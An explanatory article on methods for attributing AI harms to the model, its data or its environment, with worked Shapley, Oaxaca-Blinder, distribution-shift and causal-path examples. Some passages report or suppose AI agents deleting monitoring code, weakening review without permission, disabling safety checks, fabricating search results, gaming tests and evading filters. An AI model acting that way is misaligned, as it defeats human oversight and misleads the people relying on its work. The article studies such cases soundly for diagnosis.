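# Attributing an AI system's harmful outcomes to its model, its data or its environment

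## What it means for a harm to come from the model, the data or the environment

AI systems sometimes produce outcomes that their developers and users did not want, such as an unfair difference in pay, a wrong diagnosis or a deleted file. Attribution means finding out whether such an outcome came from the trained model, the data that shaped it or the environment in which it operates. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed methods for telling these sources apart, but the methods can give different answers to what looks like the same question.

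The ride-hailing company Uber pays its drivers by a formula that takes no account of gender, so inspecting the formula alone would not have revealed a pay gap. But Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2018), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, found that men earned roughly 7% more per hour than women, and traced the whole gap to experience, location and driving speed.

The other case is a hypothetical from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on an AI safety forum, in which a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors its actions. People immediately suspect the model, but it may have deleted the code only to make the program faster. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of similar behavior in 1.9% of the real sessions it examined, with coding agents (language models that write and run code) weakening monitoring or review without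 permission. That figure counts the agents' actions, whatever the reasons for them.

### The parts, and two ways a model can go wrong

A model is a program whose parameters, which are numbers set during training, determine how it responds to each input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface.

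The learned objective, which is what a trained model pursues, may differ from what the designers intended. Bengio and colleagues name two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the objective that developers specify is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. If they reward a coding agent whenever the tests pass, it may learn to get tests to pass by any means. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly to new cases. An agent that has only practised on projects where every slow file was dispensable might learn to delete slow files.

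Training data are the examples and feedback developers use to build the model, including the label they teach it to predict. The environment is everything around the model in use: instructions, tools, users, other agents, pay rules, markets and institutions. This differs from a training environment, which is the set of tasks and rewards a model learns from by trial and error. Once the model is in use, the training environment affects its behaviour only through the parameters it learned there.

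The deleted monitoring code could reflect misalignment or a mistake. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistaken if it does not know that its outputs will lead to such harm. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They use "knowing" broadly, to include even an instinctive bias that the model picked up in training. Bengio and colleagues do not mention knowledge in their definition of misalignment, which is a propensity, or a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, that conflicts with human intentions, values or norms. Under either definition, a single bad action is not enough to distinguish misalignment from a mistake, since,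 as *Model Incrimination* points out, confusion can produce the same action.

The Uber gap fits neither description, because a fixed pay formula has no learned objective. It is closer to what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented.

### Changing one part at a time

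Saying that the model, the data or the environment caused a harm is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if that part had been different and the rest had stayed the same. The basic test is therefore to change one part, hold the others fixed, and compare the outcomes. An experimenter can swap the model while keeping the instructions, tools and tasks, rewrite the instructions while keeping the model, or retrain the same kind of model on altered data.

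It takes care to change one component while holding the others fixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research, and compares models across scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in one scaffold but passed 18 of them in at least one configuration of a second, Codex CLI. Some of those configurations also changed the model's reasoning effort, and with effort matched, the number fell to 17. Counting a pass in any one of several configurations is also lenient, since extra attempts alone would lead to some passes. Still, most of these failures evidently came from the scaffold, which is part of the environment. Other behaviour stayed the same when the model was moved between scaffolds, and some failures appeared only when an agent's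 speed was incompatible with a particular scaffold's limits.

Failures that depend on a match of this kind are the hardest to attribute. Suppose a company gives its coding agent a newer model and, in the same month, starts setting it tight deadlines. The harm is that the agent sometimes disables a safety check, and the company records the share of tasks in which this happens.

| | Calm setting | Pressured setting |
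|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 4% |
| New model | 3% | 20% |

The company normally sees only two of these rates, 1% before the changes and 20% after. The other two are counterfactual, so someone has to measure them by running the old model under deadlines and the new model without them. This takes many runs when harms are rare. Telling a 1% rate from a 3% rate by common statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) takes nearly 800 runs of each model.

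With all four rates in hand, the rise of 19 percentage points comes apart as follows. The new model on its own adds 2 points (3 − 1). The deadlines on their own add 3 (4 − 1). If the two effects simply added up, the harm rate would now be 6%. It is 20%, and the missing 14 points are the interaction, the part of the outcome that appears only when both causes are present:

20 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 14

So nearly three quarters of the rise can't be attributed to either change alone. Perhaps the new model is more persistent, and persistence does little damage until a deadline makes the safety check an obstacle. Safety engineers have long worried about this sort of accident. Bengio and colleagues list a method called systems-theoretic process analysis, which examines how system parts, people and surroundings combine to cause accidents, not only how single components fail.

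### Why no single division is forced

A company may still want to divide the whole 14-point rise among its causes. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) addresses this problem for single outputs, such as a credit score that jumps when both the scoring model and the customer's finances have changed. Its procedure replaces the old causes with the new ones one by one, and attributes to each cause the change in output that results from replacing it.

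The trouble is that the order matters. Change the model first and it gets 2 points, which leaves 17 for the setting. Change the setting first and it gets 3, which leaves 16 for the model. Budhathoki and colleagues regard this dependence on order as arbitrary and remove it with the Shapley rule, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for cooperative games. The rule works out each part's contribution in every possible order and takes the average:

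- Model: ½ × [(3 − 1) + (20 − 4)] = ½ × (2 + 16) = 9
- Setting: ½ × [(4 − 1) + (20 − 3)] = ½ × (3 + 17) = 10

With two parts, this amounts to cutting the interaction in half and giving 7 points to each side.

| Rule | Model | Setting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part alone, interaction kept separate | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Model changed first | 2 | 17 | none |
| Setting changed first | 16 | 3 | none |
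| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 9 | 10 | none |

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applied the averaging to shifts in whole populations, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a method that uses it for the same reason, to avoid dependence on order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also presents an alternative rule that changes the parts in causal order, starting with the earliest. A deadline comes before the model's response to it, so this rule attributes 3 points to the setting and 16 to the model. It also requires much less computation, because the number of combinations to estimate grows linearly with the number of parts, whereas under the Shapley rule it doubles with each part added.

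Budhathoki and colleagues require that the shares add up to the total change and that a cause that did not change get a share of zero. Both single orders meet these requirements, and so does the average. Singling out the average takes a further requirement, that all orders be treated alike. This is a reasonable bookkeeping convention, but no experiment on the agent could show it to be right, because the four harm rates are the same under every rule.

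The average also loses information. A second company might have harm rates of 1% with the old model in calm conditions, 10% with the new model in calm conditions, 11% with the old model under deadline pressure and 20% with the new model under deadline pressure. The new model adds 9 points in either setting and the deadlines add 10 with either model, so there is no interaction. The Shapley shares are again 9 and 10, but going back to the old model while keeping the deadlines would lower this company's harm rate only to 11%, compared with 4% for the first company. Readers can't see that difference if they are given the Shapley shares without the underlying rates.

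Even the 14-point surplus depends on the choice of scale. The new model tripled the harm rate in the calm setting, and the deadlines quadrupled the old model's rate. Someone who expects separate causes to multiply would have predicted 12% and counted only 8 points as surplus. *Why did the distribution change?* notes that shares can also be negative. In a case like this one, the model's share would be negative if the new model were safer than the old one on average and the deadlines outweighed the improvement.

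### Where the parts run together

The example treats the model and the setting as factors that can vary independently. Training data are harder to fit into such a table because they affect the outcome only through the model. A harm came from the data if the same training procedure with other data would have produced a less harmful model. The same harm can therefore be attributed to both the model and the data, since the data shaped the model and the model then contributed to the harm.

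*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an incident in which Anthropic found its model Claude Opus 4.5 making up web search results after testers had planted false, defamatory content about the company in the real ones. An investigation found that the model had treated the planted text as an attack because it had been trained to ignore such attacks. The planted text, the model's interpretation of it and the earlier training were all causes.

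Data and environment overlap because data record past environments. A hiring model trained on a firm's earlier appointments learns from decisions that managers made under old rules in an old labour market. The overlap is greater in training by trial and error, where the training environment generates the data as the model acts.

An AI system can also affect its environment, and the OECD's definition of such a system includes outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". If the system's later data comes from those environments, this creates a feedback loop. For example, a navigation app that sends drivers down a side street will then record heavier traffic there. An experimenter can swap one model for another and hold the environment fixed for an afternoon, but this may be impossible over a year because the new model changes the environment.

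If the invented company's managers set tight deadlines *because* the new model worked faster, the deadlines are an effect of the model, and the whole rise of 19 points follows from the decision to install it. The split into 2, 3 and 14 still correctly describes what happens when someone sets each switch by hand, but not the consequences of deciding to install the model.

Finally, attribution depends on where the investigator draws the boundary between the model and the environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that important quantities change with the boundary. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The standing instructions that a developer writes for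 a coding agent can likewise fall on either side. They belong to the environment if the boundary encloses only the model's parameters, but not if it encloses the whole product that the customer buys. If the pressure in the example came from those instructions, a buyer comparing the old product with the new one would attribute all 19 points to the product. The argument is philosophical and comes without a formal proof, but it has a modest practical consequence for attribution that is hard to dispute. Two investigators can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much the environment contributed, until they say where they drew the boundary.

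### Cause, responsibility and remedy

People who ask where a harm came from may want to know what caused it, who is responsible, or what to change. These questions have different answers, and evidence about one does not necessarily answer the others.

The four harm rates are evidence about cause, but they do not settle responsibility, which depends on who made each choice, what they could have foreseen and what they had a duty to check. If the model's developer had warned customers against tight deadlines, the 14 points of interaction would look like the customer's fault. If the developer had never tested the model under pressure, they would look less like the customer's fault, even though the numbers in the table would be the same. Cause and responsibility are also separate in the Uber case. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference in earnings to drivers' preferences, but by "preferences"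 they mean the best choices people can make within their constraints, and they note that men and women may face different constraints. Even a complete account of the causes of the earnings difference would therefore leave open whether anyone has treated women unfairly.

The choice of remedy starts from the current situation. In the example, restoring the old model while keeping the deadlines would cut the harm rate by 16 points, from 20% to 4%. Lifting the deadlines while keeping the new model would cut it by 17 points, to 3%, so the company can take whichever step costs less. The two reductions add up to 33 points, far more than the rise of 19, because either step alone removes the interaction. The company could not have read these reductions from the 2 and 3 points of the first division or the 9 and 10 of the Shapley rule.

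Redundant causes produce the opposite result. If the new model and the deadlines had each been enough on their own to push the rate to 20%, undoing one of them would leave the rate unchanged. A test that reverses one change at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither was a cause.

The remedy also doesn't have to be applied to the part that caused the harm. Shah and colleagues plan for the possibility that training fails to produce an aligned model, and in that case they rely on monitoring and access controls, which are changes to the model's environment. The cause still matters because it determines how strong those controls must be. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a simple filter, which blocks destructive actions until a user approves them, should be enough if the agent that deleted its monitoring code was merely confused. If the deletion was deliberate subversion,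 the model will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive defences.

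## Splitting a gap statistically with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

In the deadline example, the company could measure all four harm rates by running each model in each setting. Researchers who compare groups of people can't rerun women's careers under men's pay rules, or send last year's patients through this year's hospital, so they observe only two of the four combinations and have to estimate the others. Their standard tool is the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' average outcomes into two parts. The explained part is due to the groups' different characteristics, and the unexplained part is due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics.

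The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the basic idea in 1955, to compare death rates and other rates between populations that differ in age, sex and race. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a version that uses regression, and Oaxaca applied it to the wages of men and women in the United States. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) recounts that neither knew of Kitagawa's work, and shows that her method is a special case of the regression version. The two give identical results when the outcome is a yes or no, the characteristics are categories such as age bands, and the regression is linear. Kitagawa's version needs only the rates and proportions for each category, so a hospital could join a comparison without releasing any patient's record.

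### The formula and an example

Let A(c, r) be the average outcome of people who have group c's characteristics and whose outcomes follow group r's rule. A "rule" here is just the average relation between characteristics and outcomes in a group, and nobody needs to have written it down or intended it. When men are the reference group, the analyst holds men's rule fixed and estimates what women would earn under it:

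A(men, men) − A(women, women) = [A(men, men) − A(women, men)] + [A(women, men) − A(women, women)]

The left-hand bracket is the explained part, because only the characteristics change within it. The right-hand bracket, where only the rule changes, is the unexplained part.

A(women, men) is counterfactual. To estimate it, the analyst fits a regression to the men alone, uses it to predict a wage for each woman, and averages the predictions. If the regression is a straight line with a starting wage *a* and an increment *b* for each year of experience, and *x* is a group's average experience, the formula becomes:

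gap = b(men) × [x(men) − x(women)] + [a(men) − a(women)] + [b(men) − b(women)] × x(women)

The term with men's increment is the explained part, and the rest of the gap is unexplained. With more than one characteristic, each has its own increment, and you add the products together.

Suppose men at a firm earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience, while women earn $10 plus $1 for each year. Men average 4 years of experience and women average 2. Men then earn an average of 10 + 2 × 4 = $18 an hour and women earn 10 + 1 × 2 = $12, a gap of $6.

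| Reference group | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 | (2 − 1) × 2 = 2 |
| Women | 1 × (4 − 2) = 2 | (2 − 1) × 4 = 4 |

Experience accounts for two thirds of the gap or one third of it, depending on the reference group. The $2 difference between these results is an interaction, because men both have two more years of experience and get an extra dollar for each year. Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version that reports the interaction separately. Here it would attribute $2 to experience, $2 to the pay rules and $2 to the interaction. Choosing a reference group is therefore the same problem as choosing the order in the deadline example. Each split is correct for a different question. If the firm began paying women by men's rule and nothing else changed, women's average pay would rise by $2. If it instead paid men by women's rule, men's average pay would fall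 by $4.

Economists have proposed several compromises, and *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) shows that the main ones are weighted mixtures of the two groups' rules. Reimers gave the groups equal weight, which splits the $6 into $3 explained and $3 unexplained. Cotton weighted them by size, so if men made up 60% of the staff, $3.20 would be explained and $2.80 unexplained. Neumark let the weights vary with the characteristics, so that the reference wage at each level of experience is the average of what men and women at that level earn.

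Neumark's reference can shrink the unexplained part. In an extreme version of the example, every man has exactly 4 years of experience and every woman exactly 2. The average wage at 4 years is then the men's wage, and the average wage at 2 years is the women's. Everyone earns the reference wage, so nothing remains unexplained, although women still get half as much for each year of experience. The other references have a different weakness here, since they depend on guessing what a man with 2 years of experience would earn when the firm employs no such man. Flachaire and Picard advise users of Neumark's reference to leave out characteristics that correlate with group membership but should not affect pay. They conclude that the choice of reference has to rest on economic assumptions.

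They also show how to estimate all these versions with double machine learning. One algorithm predicts the outcome from the characteristics, another predicts which group a person belongs to, and a formula combines the predictions so that modest errors in either have little effect on the result. Analysts no longer have to assume linear relationships, but they still have to choose a reference before they start. Neumark's reference uses one regression on everyone, while the others use a separate regression for each group.

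### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

In the pay example, men's longer experience widens the gap under either reference. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for cases where switching the reference reverses the direction. They compared men's and women's in-hospital death rates using the admission records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The characteristics were age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output.

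To imitate the partial data that analysts often work with, they formed 139 subsets of the patients and decomposed the gap in each subset twice, once with each sex as reference. They repeated this with five kinds of regression, including XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. A sign flip means that the explained or the unexplained part is positive with one reference and negative with the other.

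| Regression | Subsets with at least one sign flip | Of these, significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to how often an analyst would confidently reach a wrong conclusion, but even it overstates the frequency. Quintero and colleagues count a flip as significant if at least one of the two estimates is clearly different from zero, so the other may be noise. A hundred of the 139 subsets are also random samples of the same patients, so the counts are a poor guide to how common flips are across different studies. Still, the more flexible regressions flipped more often, so better prediction methods evidently don't eliminate the problem. Some of the extra flips may come from overfitting, since the smallest subsets contain only a few hundred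 patients.

In one subset of 816 patients, whose heart rate on admission was elevated but not extreme, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. With women as the reference group, the explained part of this gap is +2.1 points, which suggests that men arrived in a riskier condition. With men as the reference group, it is −0.7 points, as if the same characteristics had slightly protected them.

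The reversal comes from differences between the two regressions' coefficients. Men in this subset were 3.9 years older on average. In the women's regression, each year of age adds 0.39 points to the risk of death, so age alone accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.1 points. In the men's regression, age adds almost nothing, and a higher temperature is associated with a *lower* risk. Age very likely does affect men's survival in intensive care, so noise is probably part of the explanation. Neither the −0.7 nor the whole 3.5-point gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. But an analyst who used only women as the reference would have reported an explained part significant at the 1% level, while one who used only men would have found no significant explained part. With a neural network, the explained part is instead 0.1 points when women are the reference and a significant 5.3 points when men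 are.

More data would not always help. Quintero and colleagues construct an example without sampling noise, in which systolic blood pressure depends only on body mass index (BMI) and random variation between individuals. A well-resourced group has an average BMI of 25 and an average blood pressure of 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. A poorly resourced group has an average BMI of 27 and an average blood pressure of 100 + 1.4 × BMI. Their average blood pressures are therefore 135.4 and 137.8, so the well-resourced group's is 2.4 units lower. With that group as the reference, BMI explains 2.0 units of its advantage and leaves 0.4 unexplained, so its better care seems to help. With the other group as the reference, BMI explains 2.8 units, more than the whole advantage, so the better care seems to raise blood pressure by 0.4 units.

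Both results are correct, because the two lines cross at a BMI of 26. The well-resourced group has higher blood pressure below that point and lower blood pressure above it. With one reference the difference is measured at a BMI of 25, and with the other at 27, on opposite sides of the crossing. When rules cross like this, which group's rule is better depends on where they are compared.

How often this happens in practice is less certain. Quintero and colleagues prove that half of the possible combinations of slopes would flip the explained part if every combination were equally likely. Real combinations are not equally likely, since something that raises men's risk of dying usually raises women's too. In US census data on 871,849 full-time workers, they used linear regression and found flips in 35 of 217 income comparisons, 11 of them significant at the 5% level. Few analysts would have thought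 to worry about flips in a sample that large.

Averaging the two directions, as Kitagawa did in 1955 and as the Shapley rule would, loses information here as it did in the deadline example. In the heart-rate subset, the average explained part is +0.7 points, but the two references give explained parts with opposite signs. Quintero and colleagues argue that pooling the groups into a new reference is no less arbitrary, because there are many ways to pool them and a justification that works for wages may make no sense for hospital deaths. They recommend that analysts always report both directions. This takes almost no extra work, and some published studies already do it, while others report one direction without justifying the choice.

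### Two deployments of one model

A decomposition can also compare two deployments of the same model, such as at two hospitals or in two different years, with the model's errors as the outcome. The mix of cases then replaces the characteristics, and the relation between a case and its true outcome replaces the pay rule. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the mix *covariate shift* and a change in the relation *outcome shift* or *concept shift*. Because the model makes the same prediction for the same input in both deployments, its error rate on identical inputs can differ only if their true outcomes differ.

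Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need to return after discharge, and a second hospital then adopts it.

| | Routine cases | Complex cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% of patients, 5% errors | 20% of patients, 20% errors | 8% |
| Second hospital | 50% of patients, 8% errors | 50% of patients, 30% errors | 19% |

The error rate is 11 points higher at the second hospital. With the second hospital's mix of patients and the first hospital's error rates, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points and the changed relation for 6.5. With the first hospital's mix and the second hospital's error rates, it would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4%, so the mix accounts for 6.6 points and the changed relation for 4.4. Which cause looks larger therefore depends on which hospital is the reference. When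 one deployment comes before the other, the earlier one is usually the reference. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) follows this convention when it compares labour demand before and after the arrival of GPT models.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes that a changed mix can compound a changed relation, so part of the rise is again an interaction. The paper's attribution method accounts for the model's own parameters, and its shares add up to the total change.

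Some cases at a new site may have no counterpart at the old one, which leaves no old error rate to apply to them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the relation only on cases that are common at both sites. To find them, they train a classifier to guess which site a case came from, and give the most weight to cases where it can't tell. Their method splits a drop in performance into three parts:

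- a larger share of cases that are hard but familiar from training
- a changed relation between case and outcome, among cases common to both sites
- poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training

Each part of the gap suggests a different repair. Developers can handle hard but familiar cases by giving them more weight in the existing training data. For unfamiliar cases, they need to collect new examples. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, they may need new labelled data from the target site or extra information about each case.

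Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained mostly on people aged 25 or under was 69% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the drop mainly to the mix of cases, and retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained *only* people aged 25 or under, the method attributed the drop to unfamiliar cases, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. These tests were easier than real cases because the researchers had created the problems and knew their causes, but they show that the diagnosis can lead to the right repair.

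In a harder case, they investigated why a popular technique for adapting to new sites had failed on satellite images. The technique trains a network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. It reduced the loss from the changed mix but increased the loss from the changed relation between representation and label, and the model did no better overall.

An average can also hide larger drops in performance within subgroups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for subgroups in which either kind of shift has substantially worsened a model's performance, then test which variables could account for it. They moved a model for predicting hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1%. In a subgroup with about 42% of the new patients,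 the fall due to the changed mix was 15.4%. The test pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the changed mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup, so the apparent difference between the patient populations was partly a difference in data processing.

Knowing which subgroup is affected can also lead to a better repair. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Nebraska data to predict who has public health insurance, and its accuracy fell by 13.7% in Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, and only with respect to demographic variables, raised its score on a standard measure of ranking quality from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining it for everyone raised the score to 73.0 but made predictions worse in another subgroup. The uncertainty ranges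 for the two scores overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall, but it did no worse with a much smaller change.

An analyst may want to know whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed at all before asking how much damage the change did. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) tests this by training two classifiers to predict which dataset a record came from. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the outcome. If the outcome makes the prediction more accurate, the relation must differ between the datasets, because a change in the mix of inputs would already be visible in the inputs. On 202 pairs of datasets, this measure perfectly separated changes in the mix from changes in the relation. So did one older measure, but it fails when records have many variables.

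Organisations also often update the model while the data are changing, which complicates the split. *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of new data on the old model from the effect of switching models on the new data. It adds the absolute sizes of the two effects, so the result is an upper limit on the change, not an exact split. Suppose the second hospital replaced its model and its errors fell from 19% to 15%. The new data would have added 11 points and the new model removed 4, so the net rise from the first hospital would be 7 points, while the upper limit would be 15 points.

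### What "explained" and "unexplained" mean

The unexplained part of a gap is not a clean measure of discrimination, or of bias in a model, because it also includes the effects of everything the analyst failed to measure. To demonstrate this, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the West Virginia data on which they trained an employment model. The model's accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between case and outcome. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The relation had appeared to change because the original data did not record a difference between the two populations. Such cases are probably common, since *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024)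 describes changed relations as prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables, whereas a change in the mix of cases is more typical in image recognition.

The unexplained part of a wage gap also depends on which variables are adjusted for. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, analysed a long-running US survey in which women earned 77.5% as much as men. Adjusting for the usual summaries, like years of experience, schooling and broad occupation, raised the figure to 88.6%. Adjusting for full job histories, using a model trained on about 24 million résumés to predict a person's next job, raised it to between 90.4% and 93.4%. The unexplained gap therefore fell from 11.4% of men's pay to between 6.6% and 9.6%, using the same pay data.

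The job histories contain details that the summaries leave out. For example, managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians earn more than other managers, and 83% of them are men. A missing detail distorts the split only if it is related to both pay and gender. A model tuned only to predict pay may discard details that barely improve its predictions but differ greatly between men and women, so Vafa and colleagues developed three ways of tuning it to keep them. These three methods produced the range from 90.4% to 93.4%. Each estimate has a standard error of only 0.1 points, so the choice of method affects the result far more than sampling error does.

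With automated decisions, the unexplained part can mislead in either direction. A lending model that does not receive gender gives the same score to men and women with the same inputs. If an analyst has every input and estimates the model's rule correctly, the unexplained part will be exactly zero, however unfair the inputs are. If the analyst lacks some of the inputs, the unexplained part may be large, even though the model gives identical applications the same score.

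The explained part of a gap can also reflect discrimination. If the firm in the pay example refused to hire women until a few years ago, women there have less experience because of discrimination, yet the effect on their pay falls in the explained part. The same caution applies to Uber's pay gap.

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, argues that choosing which characteristics to adjust for is a value judgement about which differences are fair. Jackson's example is blood pressure control among black and white patients with high blood pressure in the United States. Black patients more often lack insurance and face other barriers to care, so they have more chronic illness by the time they first see a doctor. Adjusting for that illness removes part of the effect of those barriers from the measured disparity. But black patients are typically younger,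 and younger patients' blood pressure is easier to control, so not adjusting for age would hide part of the disparity. The choice of adjustments also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a regulator ranked clinics without adjusting for earlier illness, those with the sickest patients would score worse and might start to avoid complex cases.

These two cautions conflict, because adding characteristics makes the unexplained part a better estimate of unequal pay for equal careers but also moves more of the consequences of past discrimination into the explained part. If women stayed out of engineering because employers turned them away, adjusting for past work in engineering removes that harm from the unexplained gap. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) sets out the further assumptions an analyst needs to interpret the parts as effects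 of changing a characteristic. Separating the fair from the unfair share of a difference in experience also requires a causal account of how the difference arose, and the analysis of path-specific effects starts from such an account.

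## Tracing a gap along causal paths

To study how a difference between groups arose, analysts draw a causal diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Analysts can then follow each path from group membership to the outcome and estimate how much of the gap it accounts for.

The usual teaching example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) reports that Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women applied more often than men to the most selective departments. A diagram of the process has arrows from gender to department, from department to admission, and from gender to admission.

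A structural causal model turns the diagram into equations, one for each variable with an arrow pointing into it:

department = f(gender, U₁)

admission = g(gender, department, U₂)

U₁ and U₂ stand for background factors outside the diagram, such as an applicant's interests. To intervene on a variable, the analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For example, to send every applicant to the history department, the analyst replaces the first equation with "history". This differs from looking only at the people who chose history, who may also have had better or worse grades than other applicants. Grades would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes department and admission correlate even if neither affects the other. For a counterfactual about one person, the analyst keeps that person's background factors, changes the gender and recalculates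 everything that follows from it.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Suppose a university has two departments, with invented figures that give overall admission rates close to Berkeley's.

| | Men who apply there | Women who apply there | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective department | 60% | 30% | 60% | 64% |
| More selective department | 40% | 70% | 20% | 22% |
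| Whole university | | | 44% | 34.6% |

Women's overall rate is 9.4 points lower, even though both departments admit women slightly more often. Dividing this difference takes a nested counterfactual, Y(woman, D(man)), where Y is admission and D is the department. Read aloud, it is the result an applicant would get if the committee saw a woman, but she had applied to the department she would have chosen as a man. With women's admission rates and men's choices of department, the average is 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 22 = 47.2%. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, define the two effects as follows:

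- direct effect = Y(woman, D(man)) − Y(man, D(man)) = 47.2 − 44 = +3.2 points
- indirect effect = Y(woman, D(woman)) − Y(woman, D(man)) = 34.6 − 47.2 = −12.6 points

The arithmetic is the same as in an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and the results likewise depend on the order in which the variables change. If department changes before gender, the effects are −12 and +2.6. The causal diagram adds a reason for treating department as a consequence of gender, and a list of assumptions under which the two parts are real effects.

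Tracing a gap along causal paths doesn't settle which effects are fair. Many people would see the indirect effect as a matter of free choice, but Loftus and colleagues quote the original Berkeley study, which concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

Part of a gap can be a spurious effect, which arises because group membership and the outcome are both linked to something else. In Jackson's blood-pressure example, age accounted for part of the difference between black and white patients, but race doesn't cause age. Loftus and colleagues would not call a decision unfair because of a spurious effect unless the common cause itself deserved protection, while other researchers count such effects as a form of discrimination. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path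 Decomposition*, point out that the causal paths alone may not add up to the whole gap, so they use the Shapley rule to divide a model's disparity among the spurious paths as well.

### Effects along a single path

Diagrams with more variables have more than one indirect path. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a path-specific effect as the change in the outcome when a change in the first variable spreads only along the chosen path.

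*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) works through a college admissions example. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. It might accept race's influence on the score through preparation but object to the influence that runs from opportunities straight to the score, because that may reflect access to test coaching.

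For an applicant from group *a*, the counterfactual for the rejected path is

D(a, T(E(b), M(E(a))))

where D is the decision and *b* is the other group. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The applicant prepares for college with group *a*'s opportunities, then takes the test with that preparation but with group *b*'s access to coaching, and the committee sees the resulting score next to the applicant's real race. The path-specific effect is the difference between this decision and the real one.

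### When the effects can be computed

In the two-department example, observed rates could replace the counterfactual ones because nothing outside the diagram affected both the choice of department and admission. If earlier grades affect both, and the university has recorded them, an analyst can do the same calculation among applicants with similar grades and average the results. Chiappa and Gillam note that if nobody recorded the grades, ordinary methods such as regression can't estimate the effect. Randomly assigning gender wouldn't help either, because grades would still affect both department choice and admission.

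The coaching path has a worse problem, because opportunities lie on both the chosen path and an excluded path through preparation. The formula therefore gives the same person group *b*'s opportunities for the test and group *a*'s for everything else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) cites a 2005 theorem showing that experiments cannot identify an effect when a chosen and an excluded path share a variable in this way. The analyst then needs stronger assumptions about how the counterfactuals are related, or a simulation with known equations. Nilforoshan and colleagues could compute the effect because they wrote the equations for their applicants.

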